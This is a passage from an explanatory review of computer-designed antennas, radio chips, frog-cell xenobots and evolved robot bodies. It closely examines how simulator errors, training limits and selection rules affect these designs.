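The team scored its antennas with the Numerical Electromagnetics Code, an established program that divides a wire into short segments and calculates the current in each. These currents determine the antenna's gain in every direction. The program is based on Maxwell's equations, which are accurate, and the properties of a copper-like wire are easy to measure. The antenna simulation involved nothing as uncertain as the friction between plastic feet and a floor, which GOLEM's researchers had to guess for their simulator.

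If simulator errors vary only a tenth as much as the designs' real merit, they account for about 1% of the winning design's lead, according to the earlier calculation about selection. A search can then test a very large number of designs before errors become a serious problem.

The simulation was still approximate. The satellite was 13 to 15 wavelengths across, so simulating all of it would have been slow, and the program instead treated its top as an infinite metal sheet. The team then checked the few best designs with a slower, more accurate calculation that used a sheet of the right size and shape.

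The same group also used evolutionary search to design an antenna for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite. The satellite needed an array of 46 elements, and the original specification called for two types, one that only received and one that also transmitted. People chose the general form, a row of metal crosses along a central axis, and the search determined the height of the row and the size and spacing of the crosses. The search began with about 150 evolutionary runs, followed by two rounds of hill climbing, in which a program repeatedly makes small random changes to one design and keeps those that help. The limits on the three stages allowed almost 25 million evaluations in total.

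Only one design exceeded the specification, and it did so for both types of element. The team analysed it with a second, more accurate simulator. This was a useful safeguard, because a design that had scored well only because of an error in the first simulator would probably have scored worse in one with different errors. The team then adjusted the design slightly and built it, and Linden and colleagues found that the measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The mission's managers would decide whether the antenna flew.

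Testing is also unusually conclusive for an antenna. Engineers rotate it in a chamber and record the signal at each angle, so they directly measure the quantities specified in the requirements. The antenna has no moving parts, and its pattern is the same for weak and strong signals. Once it has been measured at the right frequencies and angles, it is unlikely to behave differently in use, as long as the test mounting was realistic and the wire keeps its shape. Tests are less conclusive for a walking robot, which may succeed on one floor and fail on the next.

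An accurate simulator does not guarantee a good design, however. Hackaday's *Bruteforcing Accidental Antenna Designs* (2026) describes a hobbyist called Janne, with almost no experience of antennas, who had language models write most of the code for an automatic antenna designer. Janne checked the designs with an established open-source simulator and made a few as circuit boards. The boards performed about as predicted, so the reality gap was small, but the search had not found a very good antenna.

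Computed designs for optical components also work well when built. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports on three tiny parts for chips that use light instead of electric current. Toby Bi and colleagues specified for an algorithm what each part should do to the light and how sharply its edges could curve, since a factory cannot make arbitrarily fine shapes. They then manufactured the parts, and the mirrors, about 11 micrometres long, reflected up to 98.5% of the light.

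### Wireless chips that look like QR codes

A group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University, including Emir Ali Karahan, applies a related method to the radio chips in phones and radars. According to Princeton University (2025), wireless engineers noticed the work in 2022, when it won the top award at the International Microwave Symposium. At very high frequencies, the shape of the metal on a chip affects the signal as much as the transistors do. Designers normally start from a known arrangement of standard shapes and adjust the dimensions. According to the abstract of a talk by Sengupta, published by the IEEE Solid-State Circuits Society, there is no reason to think this approach is optimal. Thompson had made a similar argument about digital circuits.

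The Princeton group instead divides an area of the chip into small square pixels, each with or without metal. The designer specifies how much of a signal entering at each connection should come back and how much should emerge at the others. According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a neural network predicts these quantities for any pattern of pixels, and an evolutionary algorithm uses the predictions to search for a pattern that meets the specification. The group has designed antennas, filters and power splitters this way. The network replaces a full electromagnetic simulation, which *Survival of the Fastest* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes as prohibitively slow to repeat throughout the design process.

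The group later added reinforcement learning and diffusion models, which produce a layout by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, a summary of an article by Sengupta, says that a diffusion model can produce a layout ready for manufacture in about six minutes, and that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You makes a weaker claim, that the layouts matched experienced engineers' designs on manufactured chips and in some cases outperformed them. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) cites the group's conference papers, which include work on power amplifiers for frequencies from 30 to 120 GHz.

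Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi, at the University of Southern California, design chips without a neural network. According to Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, their program starts with a simple shape such as a spiral, adds or removes metal at random, runs a full simulation after every change, and keeps only the changes that improve performance. The program can use up to seven layers of metal, while the earlier Princeton work used one. A single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts, and Chenna calculates that producing enough training data for a neural network would take decades. A commercial factory has made the chips. Their power amplifiers, which drive the antenna in a wireless device, were more than 30% efficient at the very high frequencies that car radars use.

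Neither group can fully explain its designs. Sengupta told SciTechDaily that people "cannot really understand them, but they can work better". Chenna cannot explain why the shapes work, and Hashemi, who has designed such chips for almost 30 years, says he cannot explain why the computer's designs are better than his own. Their ignorance is milder than Thompson's, because a standard simulator can calculate what these metal patterns will do, while no simulation reproduced the timing mechanism in his circuit. The designers still lack a short account of why a pattern works that they could use to draw the next one by hand.

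These reports describe only the chips that worked, so nobody can work out from them how often the computer's proposals fail. *K-TRAIL* (Saha, Newell and colleagues, 2026) explains why failures happen. A neural network trained on simulated layouts mostly interpolates between the examples it has seen, but adding a single pixel of metal can change a layout's response substantially. The network's errors can therefore lead the search to choose a layout that fails in a full simulation. Maxwell's equations are as reliable here as they were for the ST5 antenna, but the search no longer uses them directly. Selection favours designs that benefit from the network's errors, just as it favoured designs that benefited from errors in Sims's physics.

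K-TRAIL deals with this by putting the real simulator back into the process. A diffusion model develops a group of candidate layouts together. At a few points, the program simulates all of them and compares the differences between the layouts with the differences between their responses. From this it estimates which changes would bring the response closer to the target and shifts every layout accordingly. It then simulates the finished layouts and picks the best match. Saha and colleagues still treat the full simulation as the final guarantee of correctness, because a layout that resembles the training examples may not do what the designer asked for.

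## Xenobots: computer-designed machines made of frog cells

No theory predicts the behaviour of living tissue as well as Maxwell's equations predict that of an antenna. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020), in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, nevertheless used a simulator to design machines made of frog cells. A program chose the shape of each body and the position of its muscle, and a biologist then layered and cut real tissue to match. The machines are less than a millimetre across and crawl along the bottom of a dish of salt water. They became known as xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*.

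### From five million designs to one

The simulated body was built on a grid of 8 × 8 × 7 small cubes. Each of the 448 positions could be empty or hold either passive tissue (skin) or contracting tissue (heart muscle), which allows about 6 × 10²¹³ arrangements. The genotype was a pattern-producing network, an indirect encoding like the one Li and colleagues used. The only controller was a fixed rhythm that made every muscle cube swell and shrink twice a second. The score was the distance the body moved in 10 simulated seconds.

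Kriegman (2020), in *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine*, his doctoral thesis, gives the numbers for each stage.

| Stage | What happened | Designs left |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 100 separate searches of 1,000 generations tested about 5.1 million designs | 100, the best from each search |
| Noise filter | The program made 20 copies of each design with randomly shifted muscle timing, and ranked the designs by how well the copies moved | 100, in a new order |
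| Build filter | The team checked the designs in order and rejected the first 14 | 1, the fifteenth |
| Manufacture | A biologist shaped frog tissue by hand | 6 bodies of the same design |

The team had no model of when real heart cells would contract, so the noise filter favoured designs that worked with many different timings. The idea came from Jakobi's work on noise in simulators.

The build filter had three rules. The top and bottom layers each had to consist of a single tissue, because the biologist built the body in layers. Gaps had to be at least 100 micrometres wide, about an eighth of the body's length, because frog cells close smaller gaps. At least half of the body had to be passive.

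The third rule limited muscle because the team wanted room for future organs or cargo, and because muscle uses more energy, which shortens the machine's life. It had little to do with whether anyone could build the body. Twelve of the 14 rejected designs had too much muscle, and three of those broke no other rule. The choice of which design to build therefore depended on the team's plans for later machines, as well as on the search and the limits of surgery.

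### Designs that failed to transfer

In the team's first attempt, the simulated bodies moved on dry land, and the search could set the timing of each muscle cube. The winning designs were made entirely of muscle and moved in bounds, and they were completely off the ground 47% of the time on average. The real bodies always kept part of their underside on the dish.

The team changed the simulator to imitate water, with much weaker gravity and some drag, and slowed the muscles from five beats a second to two. It also stopped the search from adjusting the timing. Each new family of designs received a random timing pattern, which its descendants kept, so the search had to find shapes that turned uncoordinated pushes into steady movement. The new winning designs touched the floor 93% of the time, compared with 53% before.

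Heart muscle can only contract, but the team knowingly let the simulated muscle also expand beyond its resting size, because this gave more force and faster designs. Kriegman considered it unnecessary to correct this error because the behaviour still transferred to the real xenobots.

Designs for other tasks did not get as far. When the team evolved bodies to carry an object, the program ended a trial if the object sank into the floor. But in simulated water, a light object could touch the floor without sinking into it, so most of the evolved designs pushed or dragged the object instead of carrying it. The fitness function was misspecified, and the team fixed it by requiring tissue all around the object. In another experiment, bodies evolved limbs that could throw an object, but they were all muscle and needed exact timing, so they failed the build filter. The team built one hollow body that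 might have held cargo, but it had no muscle.

### Six bodies, upright and upside down

To make each body for the movement tests, Douglas Blackiston placed tissue that would become heart muscle between two pieces that would become skin. The layers healed together within an hour, and he later trimmed them with forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. The finished bodies contained about 5,000 cells and could live for days or weeks without food. According to the workshop report *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), Josh Bongard, another member of the team, described turning an evolved design into a real xenobot as often laborious.

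The skin of a frog embryo normally grows cilia, tiny beating hairs that push water. In early trials every body with cilia moved, so movement alone would not have shown that a design worked. The team therefore injected the embryos with RNA that suppressed the cilia, leaving muscle as the only source of movement.

It then compared the direction of travel with the simulator's prediction, counting four possible directions: forward, backward, left and right. All six bodies went the predicted way, but one hardly moved, so Kriegman counted only five successes. If each body had a one in four chance of going the right way by luck, the probability of five or more successes out of six would be

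6 × (1/4)⁵ × (3/4) + (1/4)⁶ ≈ 0.005

Next, the team turned the bodies upside down, which lifted the muscle off the dish. Both the simulated design and the real bodies travelled much less far when inverted. Only one of the six real bodies still moved forward appreciably, probably because its muscle lay deeper in the body. The paper reports a p-value below 0.0001 for the drop in the real bodies, calculated by treating repeated trials of the same body as separate observations. If each body counts once, the same test on six bodies cannot give a p-value below 1/64, or about 0.016. The effect is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

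Turning the body over shows that the position of the muscle matters, but not that a search was needed to find it. A body sketched quickly by hand, with muscle on its underside, might also crawl when upright and stall when inverted. The direct test would be to build hand-drawn or random bodies with the same amount of muscle, but the team's statistical comparisons did not include any.

The finer details of the evolved shape probably mattered little. Kriegman measured the largest mismatch between simulated and real tissue in each of several images, and the average was 38% of the body's diameter, or about three of the eight cubes. He took these measurements on bodies made by a slower, more accurate method than the one used for the movement tests.

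### What the simulator left out

The simulator treated the timing of the heart cells as random, but in the dish the cells coordinated their contractions, which helped the bodies move. The bodies also closed cuts within 10 minutes. The simulator modeled neither ability, so the search could not have selected for either.

Thompson's circuit also depended on physics that nobody had modelled, but he scored his designs on the real chip, so evolution could exploit those effects. The xenobots' unmodelled behaviour appeared only after the search was over. It happened to help, but living tissue could just as easily have worked against the design, as it does when it closes a narrow gap in the designed shape. The surprises in Sims's simulations came from faults in the simulated physics, while those in xenobots arose because the simulator left out most of what the cells can do.

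Frog tissue can move, heal and gather debris without any design, so almost any design made from it can look good. A designed body is therefore best judged against the same tissue left alone. Suppressing the cilia was one way to remove the tissue's own movement, but later xenobots kept their cilia and lacked that safeguard. In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues (2021) also gave such machines a simple memory, using a protein that records exposure to light of a particular wavelength. This was ordinary engineering, since people chose and added the protein.

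### Self-replication with and without a designed shape

*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) provides the best comparison between designed and undesigned tissue. A patch of future skin removed from an early frog embryo forms a ball and grows cilia within days, without any sculpting. The team put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could develop over five days into new swimming balls, which could then make piles of their own. No new balls developed when the parent balls were absent.

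In four of five trials the process stopped after one generation of offspring, and in the fifth it stopped after two. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers.

The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better parent shape. The program simulated nine copies of each shape among loose cells and scored them by

f = g + s/p

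where g is the number of generations completed, s is the size of the largest pile at the end, and p is the size a pile needs to become an offspring, set at 108 cubes. A group that completed two generations and then made a pile of 54 cubes would score 2.5. The fraction rewards near misses, so the search can improve a shape that does not yet replicate.

Many of the 49 searches produced a C-shape with a narrow mouth that catches loose cells and pushes them together. Blackiston's tissue-cutting technique could make this shape, and the team tested it in three trials.

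| Parents | Generations of offspring in each trial | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Undesigned balls | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| C-shapes from the search | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 |

The design therefore added about 1.8 generations to the 1.2 that the tissue managed without it. (The paper calls this an increase of 250%, but 3.0 is 2.5 times 1.2, an increase of 150%.) The true benefit may be larger, since a fungal infection cut short the trial of the design that reached two generations. A higher density of loose cells does not explain the difference, because the only trial in which balls reached two generations had the highest density. But three trials are few, and for each generation people had to move the offspring to a fresh dish, supply more stem cells, and pick the largest 12 to be the next parents.

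The C-shaped parents produced ordinary balls, not more C-shapes, so only the first generation benefited directly from the design. Their first offspring were larger, and a line that starts larger can shrink for more generations before it fails. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring correlated very strongly with the number of generations.

The undesigned balls had already replicated, and the algorithm's search extended the process. The public announcement, *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021), overstated the algorithm's role in its summary, "AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication".

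### Robots, organisms or pieces of frog skin

Some developmental biologists objected on social media that a xenobot is neither a robot nor engineered. They said it was an animal cap, their established name for the patch of embryo the balls come from. *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023) contains separate replies from the four original authors, who disagree with each other.

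Blackiston agrees that the simplest designs are animal caps and that biologists have known for decades that such tissue moves. He compares the cilia and muscle to wind-up toys, calls self-replication a fragile process that the investigator must carefully adjust, and does not consider xenobots organisms. But he defends the word "machine" for tissue that somebody has shaped for a purpose, and notes that other researchers already make robots from heart muscle on an artificial frame. That defence fits the muscle-driven bodies and the C-shapes well, but it doesn't cover an unmodified ball, which Blackiston himself would call an animal cap.

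Kriegman argues that parts of animals become robots once people combine and shape them to produce a desired behaviour. He also warns against reading intelligence into xenobots' movements, such as when one seems to examine an object. Simulated bundles of motors with no senses move the same way when something tips them into a new position.

Michael Levin emphasises the cells' role more. He defines a xenobot as a "proto-organism" that frog skin cells form by default when they no longer receive the usual signals from the rest of the embryo. He uses the term "agential materials" for tissues whose parts have preferences and make decisions, so an engineer has to shape their behaviour as well as their form. *Darwin's agential materials* likewise presents xenobots as an example of cells doing something new in a new setting. The balls that form unaided support the claim that cells can do unexpected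 things, but they don't require the stronger claim that cells make decisions, since blind motors explain the movements reported by 2023. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theoretical paper on agency, treats xenobots as a stress test for its theory, not as decisive evidence.

### Newer machines with less computed design

Much of the later work relies on self-assembly. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* introduced anthrobots, swimming clusters that form by themselves from adult human cells. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, published in 2025, presents such machines as useful partly because they show how tissue develops in unfamiliar settings. *AggreBots*, from the same year, describes joining modules of ciliated tissue into larger machines, which gives people more control over the structure.

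*Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells* reports that genes for sensing sound and mechanical stimuli became more active in xenobots, even though nobody had altered the cells' genes or added chemical signals. A simulator that builds xenobots from passive and contracting cubes cannot represent such a change, so it cannot predict it.

In February 2026 Haleh Fotowat, Levin and colleagues described neurobots, which are xenobots with added nerve cells. Prisco's *Científicos desarrollan neurobots con sistemas nerviosos autoorganizados a partir de células* (2026) reports that the team inserted immature nerve cells during a 30-minute window while the ball of tissue was healing. The cells grew into working neurons that connected to one another and to cells on the surface. According to The Scientist's *Neurobots*, the machines became larger and longer, and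 some swam in looping patterns instead of simple lines or circles. Genes involved in vision also became more active, which surprised Leonid Moroz, a neuroscientist outside the project. A drug that increases nerve activity changed the neurobots' movement in ways that Fotowat's team did not see in machines without neurons, so the new nervous system affects behaviour.

No algorithm designed that nervous system, and every neurobot grew a different one. An engineer could not test one neurobot and assume the next would behave the same way, even if both came from the same procedure.

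## Evolving bodies while each one learns to move

The muscle in a xenobot beats to a fixed rhythm, and GOLEM's robots had no sensors, but a robot that has to cross rubble or push a box needs a controller that reacts to its surroundings. A controller that suits one body rarely suits another. Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) at Stanford University used computing power to address this problem. Their paper, *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, describes a system that evolves simulated bodies with limbs and trains a new controller from scratch for each one.

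### Four thousand bodies in sixteen hours

Each body has a sphere for a head and up to ten cylindrical limbs. The genotype encodes the body directly as a tree of limbs and the joints between them. A mutation can add or delete limbs, change their size or density, or alter how far a joint turns and how its motor is geared. Limbs can grow only downward. The left and right sides must match, which keeps the centre of mass on the midline and makes balancing easier to learn. These limits allow about 10¹⁸ possible bodies.

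The controller is a neural network with about 250,000 weights. Its inputs include joint angles and touch and, on uneven ground, a height map of the nearby terrain. Every controller starts with random weights and trains by reinforcement learning for 5 million interactions, each one an observation followed by an action. A child inherits a mutated copy of its parent's body but nothing the parent learned.

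Evolution proceeds by small tournaments. The program starts with 576 random bodies and trains a controller for each. It then picks four bodies at random, and the one with the highest score produces a mutated child. Once the child has trained, it joins the population and the oldest member is removed, however high its score. Up to 288 tournaments run at once without waiting for each other. Removing the oldest body limits the effect of luck. A body trains only once and may score well by chance, but its line survives only if its descendants also score well in their own training runs.

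One search used 1,152 processors for just under 16 hours and trained about 4,000 bodies over a total of 20 billion interactions. Gupta and colleagues ran three searches in each of three settings: flat ground; rough ground with randomly generated hills, steps and rubble; and rough ground where the robot also had to push a 20-centimetre box to a target. The population's average score roughly tripled in the first two settings and doubled in the third.

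The successful bodies had two, three or four legs, and some had arms. On flat ground, some robots moved by repeatedly falling forward onto a single limb attached to the head, which broke the fall and pushed them onward. Robots that evolved on rough ground often had two such limbs, which made them steadier. The box-pushing robots evolved forward-reaching arms that resembled pincers or claws.

This variety depended on a rule that ended the trial when the head dropped below half its starting height. Without that rule, almost all the robots immediately fell over and moved like snakes. Batra's humanoid similarly shuffled along on its hips.

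### Bodies from harder terrain

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether some bodies make learning easier in general. They trained new controllers for the ten best bodies from each setting on eight other tasks, including running back and forth between two points, dodging obstacles, climbing out of a bumpy bowl, walking up a slope and steering a ball. Every controller started from random weights and had the same training, so any consistent difference had to come from the bodies.

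Bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground beat bodies that had evolved on flat ground in seven of the eight tasks. Bodies that had evolved only to walk over rough ground beat the flat-ground bodies in five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, and did about as well at moving objects. When all the bodies got only a fifth of the training, both rough-ground groups did significantly better than the flat-ground bodies in all eight tasks.

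Some of this is unsurprising, since a body that evolved to push a box over hills ought to be good at pushing one up a slope. The tasks on flat ground are more interesting, because with short training, flat-ground bodies did not do best even there. But the evidence is weaker than the 50 results per task suggest, because they come from ten bodies trained five times each, and bodies from the same search may be closely related.

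### A Baldwin effect

The bodies also seemed to become easier to train as they evolved. Gupta and colleagues traced the ancestors of the 100 best final bodies in each setting and counted how much training each one needed to reach a fixed score that only the top quarter of the starting population had reached. The average training needed fell by half within ten generations. In one line of descent that evolved on flat ground, the eighth-generation body scored twice as high as its first-generation ancestor and matched that ancestor's final score in a fifth of the training time.

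They call this a morphological Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed the general idea in the 1890s. Animals cannot genetically pass on what they have learned, but, as *How morphological development can guide evolution* explains, they can pass on their capacity to acquire a trait, so learning can still influence the direction of evolution. If an animal that walks late is more likely to die young, selection favours any inherited change that makes walking quicker to learn. After many generations, a skill that once took a long time to learn may be almost instinctive.

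Gupta and colleagues claim a stronger form of the effect, because their tournaments did not penalise slow learning. Only the score at the end of training counted. They suggest that evolution found bodies that were physically easier to control. Over the generations, more of the bodies could stay upright without any control, and the bodies used less energy for what they achieved. The measure of energy was

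cost of work = E / (M g r)

where E is the energy used, M the body's mass, g gravity and r the reward it earned. In every generation they examined, bodies with a lower cost of work scored higher and learned faster. The link with high scores is partly built into the formula, since a body that earns more reward has a lower cost for the same energy. The link with fast learning is better evidence, although a correlation does not show that efficiency caused it.

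*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* describes a related test in which children inherited their parents' controllers. The gain from learning, measured as each robot's score after learning minus its score before, grew over the generations. It grew faster with evolved bodies than when every child got a random body, so evolved bodies seem to help learning, but part of the improvement also occurred with random bodies.

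### Soft robots on a common set of tests

Like most teams before them, Gupta and colleagues invented their own design space and tasks, which makes it hard to compare search methods. *Evolution Gym* (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2022) offers a shared set of 32 tasks for soft robots in a two-dimensional simulator. Each robot is a grid of squares, usually five by five. A square can be empty, rigid, soft, or an actuator that stretches and shrinks horizontally or vertically, so there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible five-by-five grids.

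The simulator guards against exploits like those Sims encountered. It limits how far the springs in the body can stretch, makes actuators move gradually, and ends the trial with a 3-point penalty if the robot folds into itself.

Bhatia and colleagues tried three ways of choosing bodies, and trained a controller from scratch for each body by reinforcement learning. The first was a simple evolutionary algorithm that changed each square of a body with 10% probability. The second evolved pattern-producing networks, which generated the bodies. The third used a statistical model to predict which bodies would score well. The simple algorithm did best overall on ten main tasks. The pattern-producing networks generally did well at walking but poorly at handling objects, possibly because they tend to produce regular bodies and a gripping part may need to be irregular.

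The team also drew robots by hand, imitating animals, and trained their controllers in the same way. In the published comparisons, at least one search beat the hand-drawn robots on every task, by very different margins:

| Task | Hand-drawn robots | Evolved robots |
|---|---|---|
| Climb between two walls | None got very far | Climbed well with leg-like parts, a long flat back that gripped the wall, and a hole in the middle |
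| Catch a falling block and carry it | The best did almost as well as the evolved robots | Slightly better |
| Slide a beam along a row of pegs | Many never got under the beam | One moved the beam past several pegs, but far from well |

These results show that a search can produce better robots than a few informed guesses, which is a lower standard than beating an engineer. Each search could train hundreds of bodies and use their scores to guide later designs, while the team drew its own robots by intuition.

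No method solved the hardest tasks, which included sliding the beam, catching a spinning object, crossing a pit of loose blocks without sinking, and lifting a box out of a hole. An evolved jumper crossed several floating platforms and then got stuck between two of them. A failure like this could come from the body, its controller or too short a search. For the lifting task, the team had enlarged the grid to fit a hand-drawn robot that they considered near-optimal, so the task was probably possible and the failure probably came from the search.

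### How a search throws away a better body

Many systems save computation by giving a child its parent's controller and then mutating either the body or the controller. But the search may discard a good body because of its controller, as happened with the invented walker D, and then settle early on a few simple bodies.

*Scalable Co-Optimization of Morphology and Control in Embodied Machines* (Cheney, Bongard and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a four-legged robot whose controller contracts each hip muscle with just enough force to swing the leg forward. If a mutation makes the legs longer, the robot could take longer strides, but it stumbles because the old force is too weak to swing the legs.

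Some invented numbers show how much the search can lose. Suppose the parent scores 20 and its controller cannot improve further. The long-legged child scores only 12 with the inherited controller but could score 30 with a suitable one, and each generation of controller mutations would close a quarter of the remaining gap to 30.

| Generations since the body changed | Parent's score | Child's score, if it survives |
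|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 20 | 26.8 |

The child would overtake its parent in the third generation, but an ordinary algorithm compares them at generation 0 and keeps the parent. It rejects nearly every other change of body for the same reason. Meanwhile the controller adapts more closely to the parent's body, so later changes to that body do more damage. Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control*, compare this to the advantage of the first company in a market. A body that appears early gains a well-adapted controller, and later bodies are eliminated before they can gain one.

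One experiment in Evolution Gym separated the effect of the body from that of the controller. Some soft robots evolved together with neural-network controllers. For others, only the body evolved, and a fixed controller made every actuator expand and contract in a simple rhythm. The robots with the fixed controller did better on both flat ground and a rope bridge, even though that controller had no sensors.

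Mertan and Cheney then took the bodies that had evolved with the fixed rhythm and trained neural networks to control them. In three of four settings, the resulting robots beat those whose bodies and networks had evolved together. Retraining networks for the co-evolved bodies brought no significant improvement. The joint search had therefore missed better bodies that neural networks could control.

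### Protecting new bodies

Cheney and colleagues solve this by comparing a body only with others that have had no more time to adapt. The program counts the generations since each robot's body last changed and treats that count as the body's age. One robot can eliminate another only if it scores higher and its body is no older than the other's. In the example, the parent's body is older than the child's, so the parent cannot eliminate the child. Once the child scores 22.4, it eliminates the parent.

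They tested this on simulated soft robots made of up to 125 cubes and ran 30 trials of 5,000 generations for each method. Each robot's score was the distance it travelled, in cube lengths.

| What the algorithm protects | Average distance | Times per trial that a child's body overtook its parent's after a worse start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.7 | 1.4 |
| New controllers | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| New bodies | 32.0 | 76.7 |

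Protecting new bodies increased the distance the robots travelled by almost half. Protecting controllers instead made no significant difference, even though it also keeps the population more varied, so variety alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Without protection, the best robots were mostly solid cubes without limbs, and their general shape had stopped changing by about generation 50. When new bodies were protected, several trials that started from different bodies arrived at the same one, which had a front leg and a back leg.

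Protection needed an adjustment for larger robots, because changing a few cubes out of 1,000 hardly makes a new body. For larger robots with sensors and neural-network controllers, protection after every mutation raised the distance only from 13.9 to 17.2. Protection only after mutations that altered more than 20% of the cubes raised it to 31.3. The team chose that threshold by trying several.

The protection rule allows for how long a body has had to learn, but not for how quickly its controller improves. Suppose the same generation produces a third robot, which scores 14 immediately but can never score more than 18. Its body is as new as the long-legged child's, and 14 beats 12, so it can eliminate the child.

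For *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential*, Mertan and Cheney trained a controller for every one of the 1,305,840 usable soft bodies on a three-by-three grid, so they could check what a search had missed. Among the best 1% of bodies, the ranking early in training had no correlation with the final ranking, so an algorithm that chose among them early was effectively choosing at random.

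They ran three algorithms 100 times each on this grid, with inherited controllers. They called a body near-optimal if its score was in the top 30% of the score range, and only 308 bodies scored that high.

| Algorithm | Runs that found a near-optimal body | Runs that ended one square away from a better body |
|---|---|---|
| Regular random newcomers, shielded while young | 17 | 78 |
| MAP-Elites | 22 | 38 |
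| Protection of new bodies | 13 | 57 |

Protection found the single best robot but had the fewest near-optimal runs. This was a simplified version of Cheney and colleagues' method that counted every change of one square as a new body, which Mertan and Cheney say may explain the difference from the earlier result. When they searched over bodies alone, using each body's known score, the search consistently found near-optimal bodies with half the population and a tenth of the generations. Searching the bodies was therefore easy, and the hard part was judging a body before its controller had adapted.

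### How long each body should train

Giving every new robot time to learn improves that judgement. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, evolution with learning took 8 generations to reach the speeds that evolution alone reached in 21. It used many more trials per generation, but needing fewer generations could be worth the extra trials if people had to build every body.

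Too little training brings back the old error in a milder form. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, distinguish how fast a body learns from how well it performs after full training. They describe the score after C rounds of training as

score = A × tanh(αC / C*)

plus random noise. A is the body's ceiling, α its learning speed, and C* the number of rounds that full training takes, which they set at 3,000. The tanh function rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1.

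In an invented example, a fast learner has a ceiling of A = 100 and a speed of α = 4, while a slow learner has A = 150 and α = 1.5. After 1,000 rounds, a common limit in this field, the fast learner leads by 87 to 69. After 2,000 rounds, the slow learner leads by 114 to 99. A search that stops training at 1,000 rounds will therefore keep the fast learner, even though the slow one has the higher ceiling. Among 250 bodies that scored highly at carrying a block, Song and colleagues found no significant correlation between ceiling and speed, so choosing fast learners does not also select for high ceilings.

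Song and colleagues evolved soft robots on three Evolution Gym tasks, giving each body between 200 and 3,000 rounds of training. The survivors' learning speed rose steadily over the generations with 200 rounds but stayed about level with 3,000. They conclude that the morphological Baldwin effect is an artefact of stopping training too early. On this view, Gupta and colleagues' limit of 5 million interactions penalised slow learners. Gupta and colleagues write that their learning curves had "largely" levelled off by then, while Song and colleagues say the published curves were still clearly rising.

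The new experiments show that a short limit can produce such an effect, but they don't settle whether it did so in the earlier work, because Song and colleagues studied flat soft robots and did not rerun the limbed ones with longer training. The two teams also measured different things. Gupta and colleagues timed how long a body took to reach a fixed score, and a higher ceiling shortens that time even if the body learns no faster. In the formula above, a body with a ceiling of A = 100 reaches a score of 60 when αC/C* is 0.69. With A = 200 and the same learning speed, it reaches 60 at 0.31, with less than half the training. Rising ceilings alone could therefore account for much of the halving that Gupta and colleagues saw.

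A preference for fast learners is also harmless in projects where the finished robot will get no more training than the candidates had, because its score after that much training is the one that matters.

Song and colleagues' own method, AdaControl, adjusts the amount of training in each generation:

1. Train every controller for 500 rounds.
2. Pick provisional survivors by score.
3. Estimate each body's learning speed from its curve so far, and divide the survivors' average by the whole population's.
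4. If the ratio is above 1.1, the selection is favouring fast learners, so train every controller for another 100 rounds and return to step 2. Stop in any case at 2,000.

AdaControl averaged 1,064 training rounds per body for carrying a block, 610 for pushing one and 584 for crossing a rope bridge, which is 65%, 80% and 81% fewer than 3,000. The best bodies were about as good as those found with full training. A simple evolutionary algorithm using AdaControl's schedule also performed about as well as two systems that use generative models to propose bodies.

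The reduction in training is smaller when compared with the usual 1,000 rounds. AdaControl then used about 40% less training on two tasks and slightly more on the third, though it found better bodies. Song and colleagues chose the threshold of 1.1 by comparing results on the same three tasks, so a new task might need a different one. On two tasks, a stricter threshold used more training but produced less varied bodies, perhaps because more exact scores made the search concentrate on a few lines of descent.

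### When changing the body is worth the cost

A team that already has a reasonable robot body could use all its computing to improve the controller, rather than evolving the body too. *Co-Design Is Powerful and Not Free* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared these two choices on a simulated two-link arm that had to reach a target without hitting fixed obstacles. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted either the controller alone or both the controller and the lengths of the links.

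Co-design helped most near obstacles. It did better than training only the controller for roughly 60 to 65% of targets in directions that faced an obstacle and in the inner part of the workspace. Zhang and colleagues also report gains at the edge of the arm's reach, but training only the controller did better at two of the three edge targets they examined closely. Changing the lengths of the arm's two links can extend its reach, which a controller cannot do, and can open a path around an obstacle. In open space, training only the controller often did as well or better. Extra variables slow the search, longer links are heavier to swing, and an arm that suits one target may be worse for those nearby. The paper's text and captions disagree about some individual targets, so its averages are more reliable.

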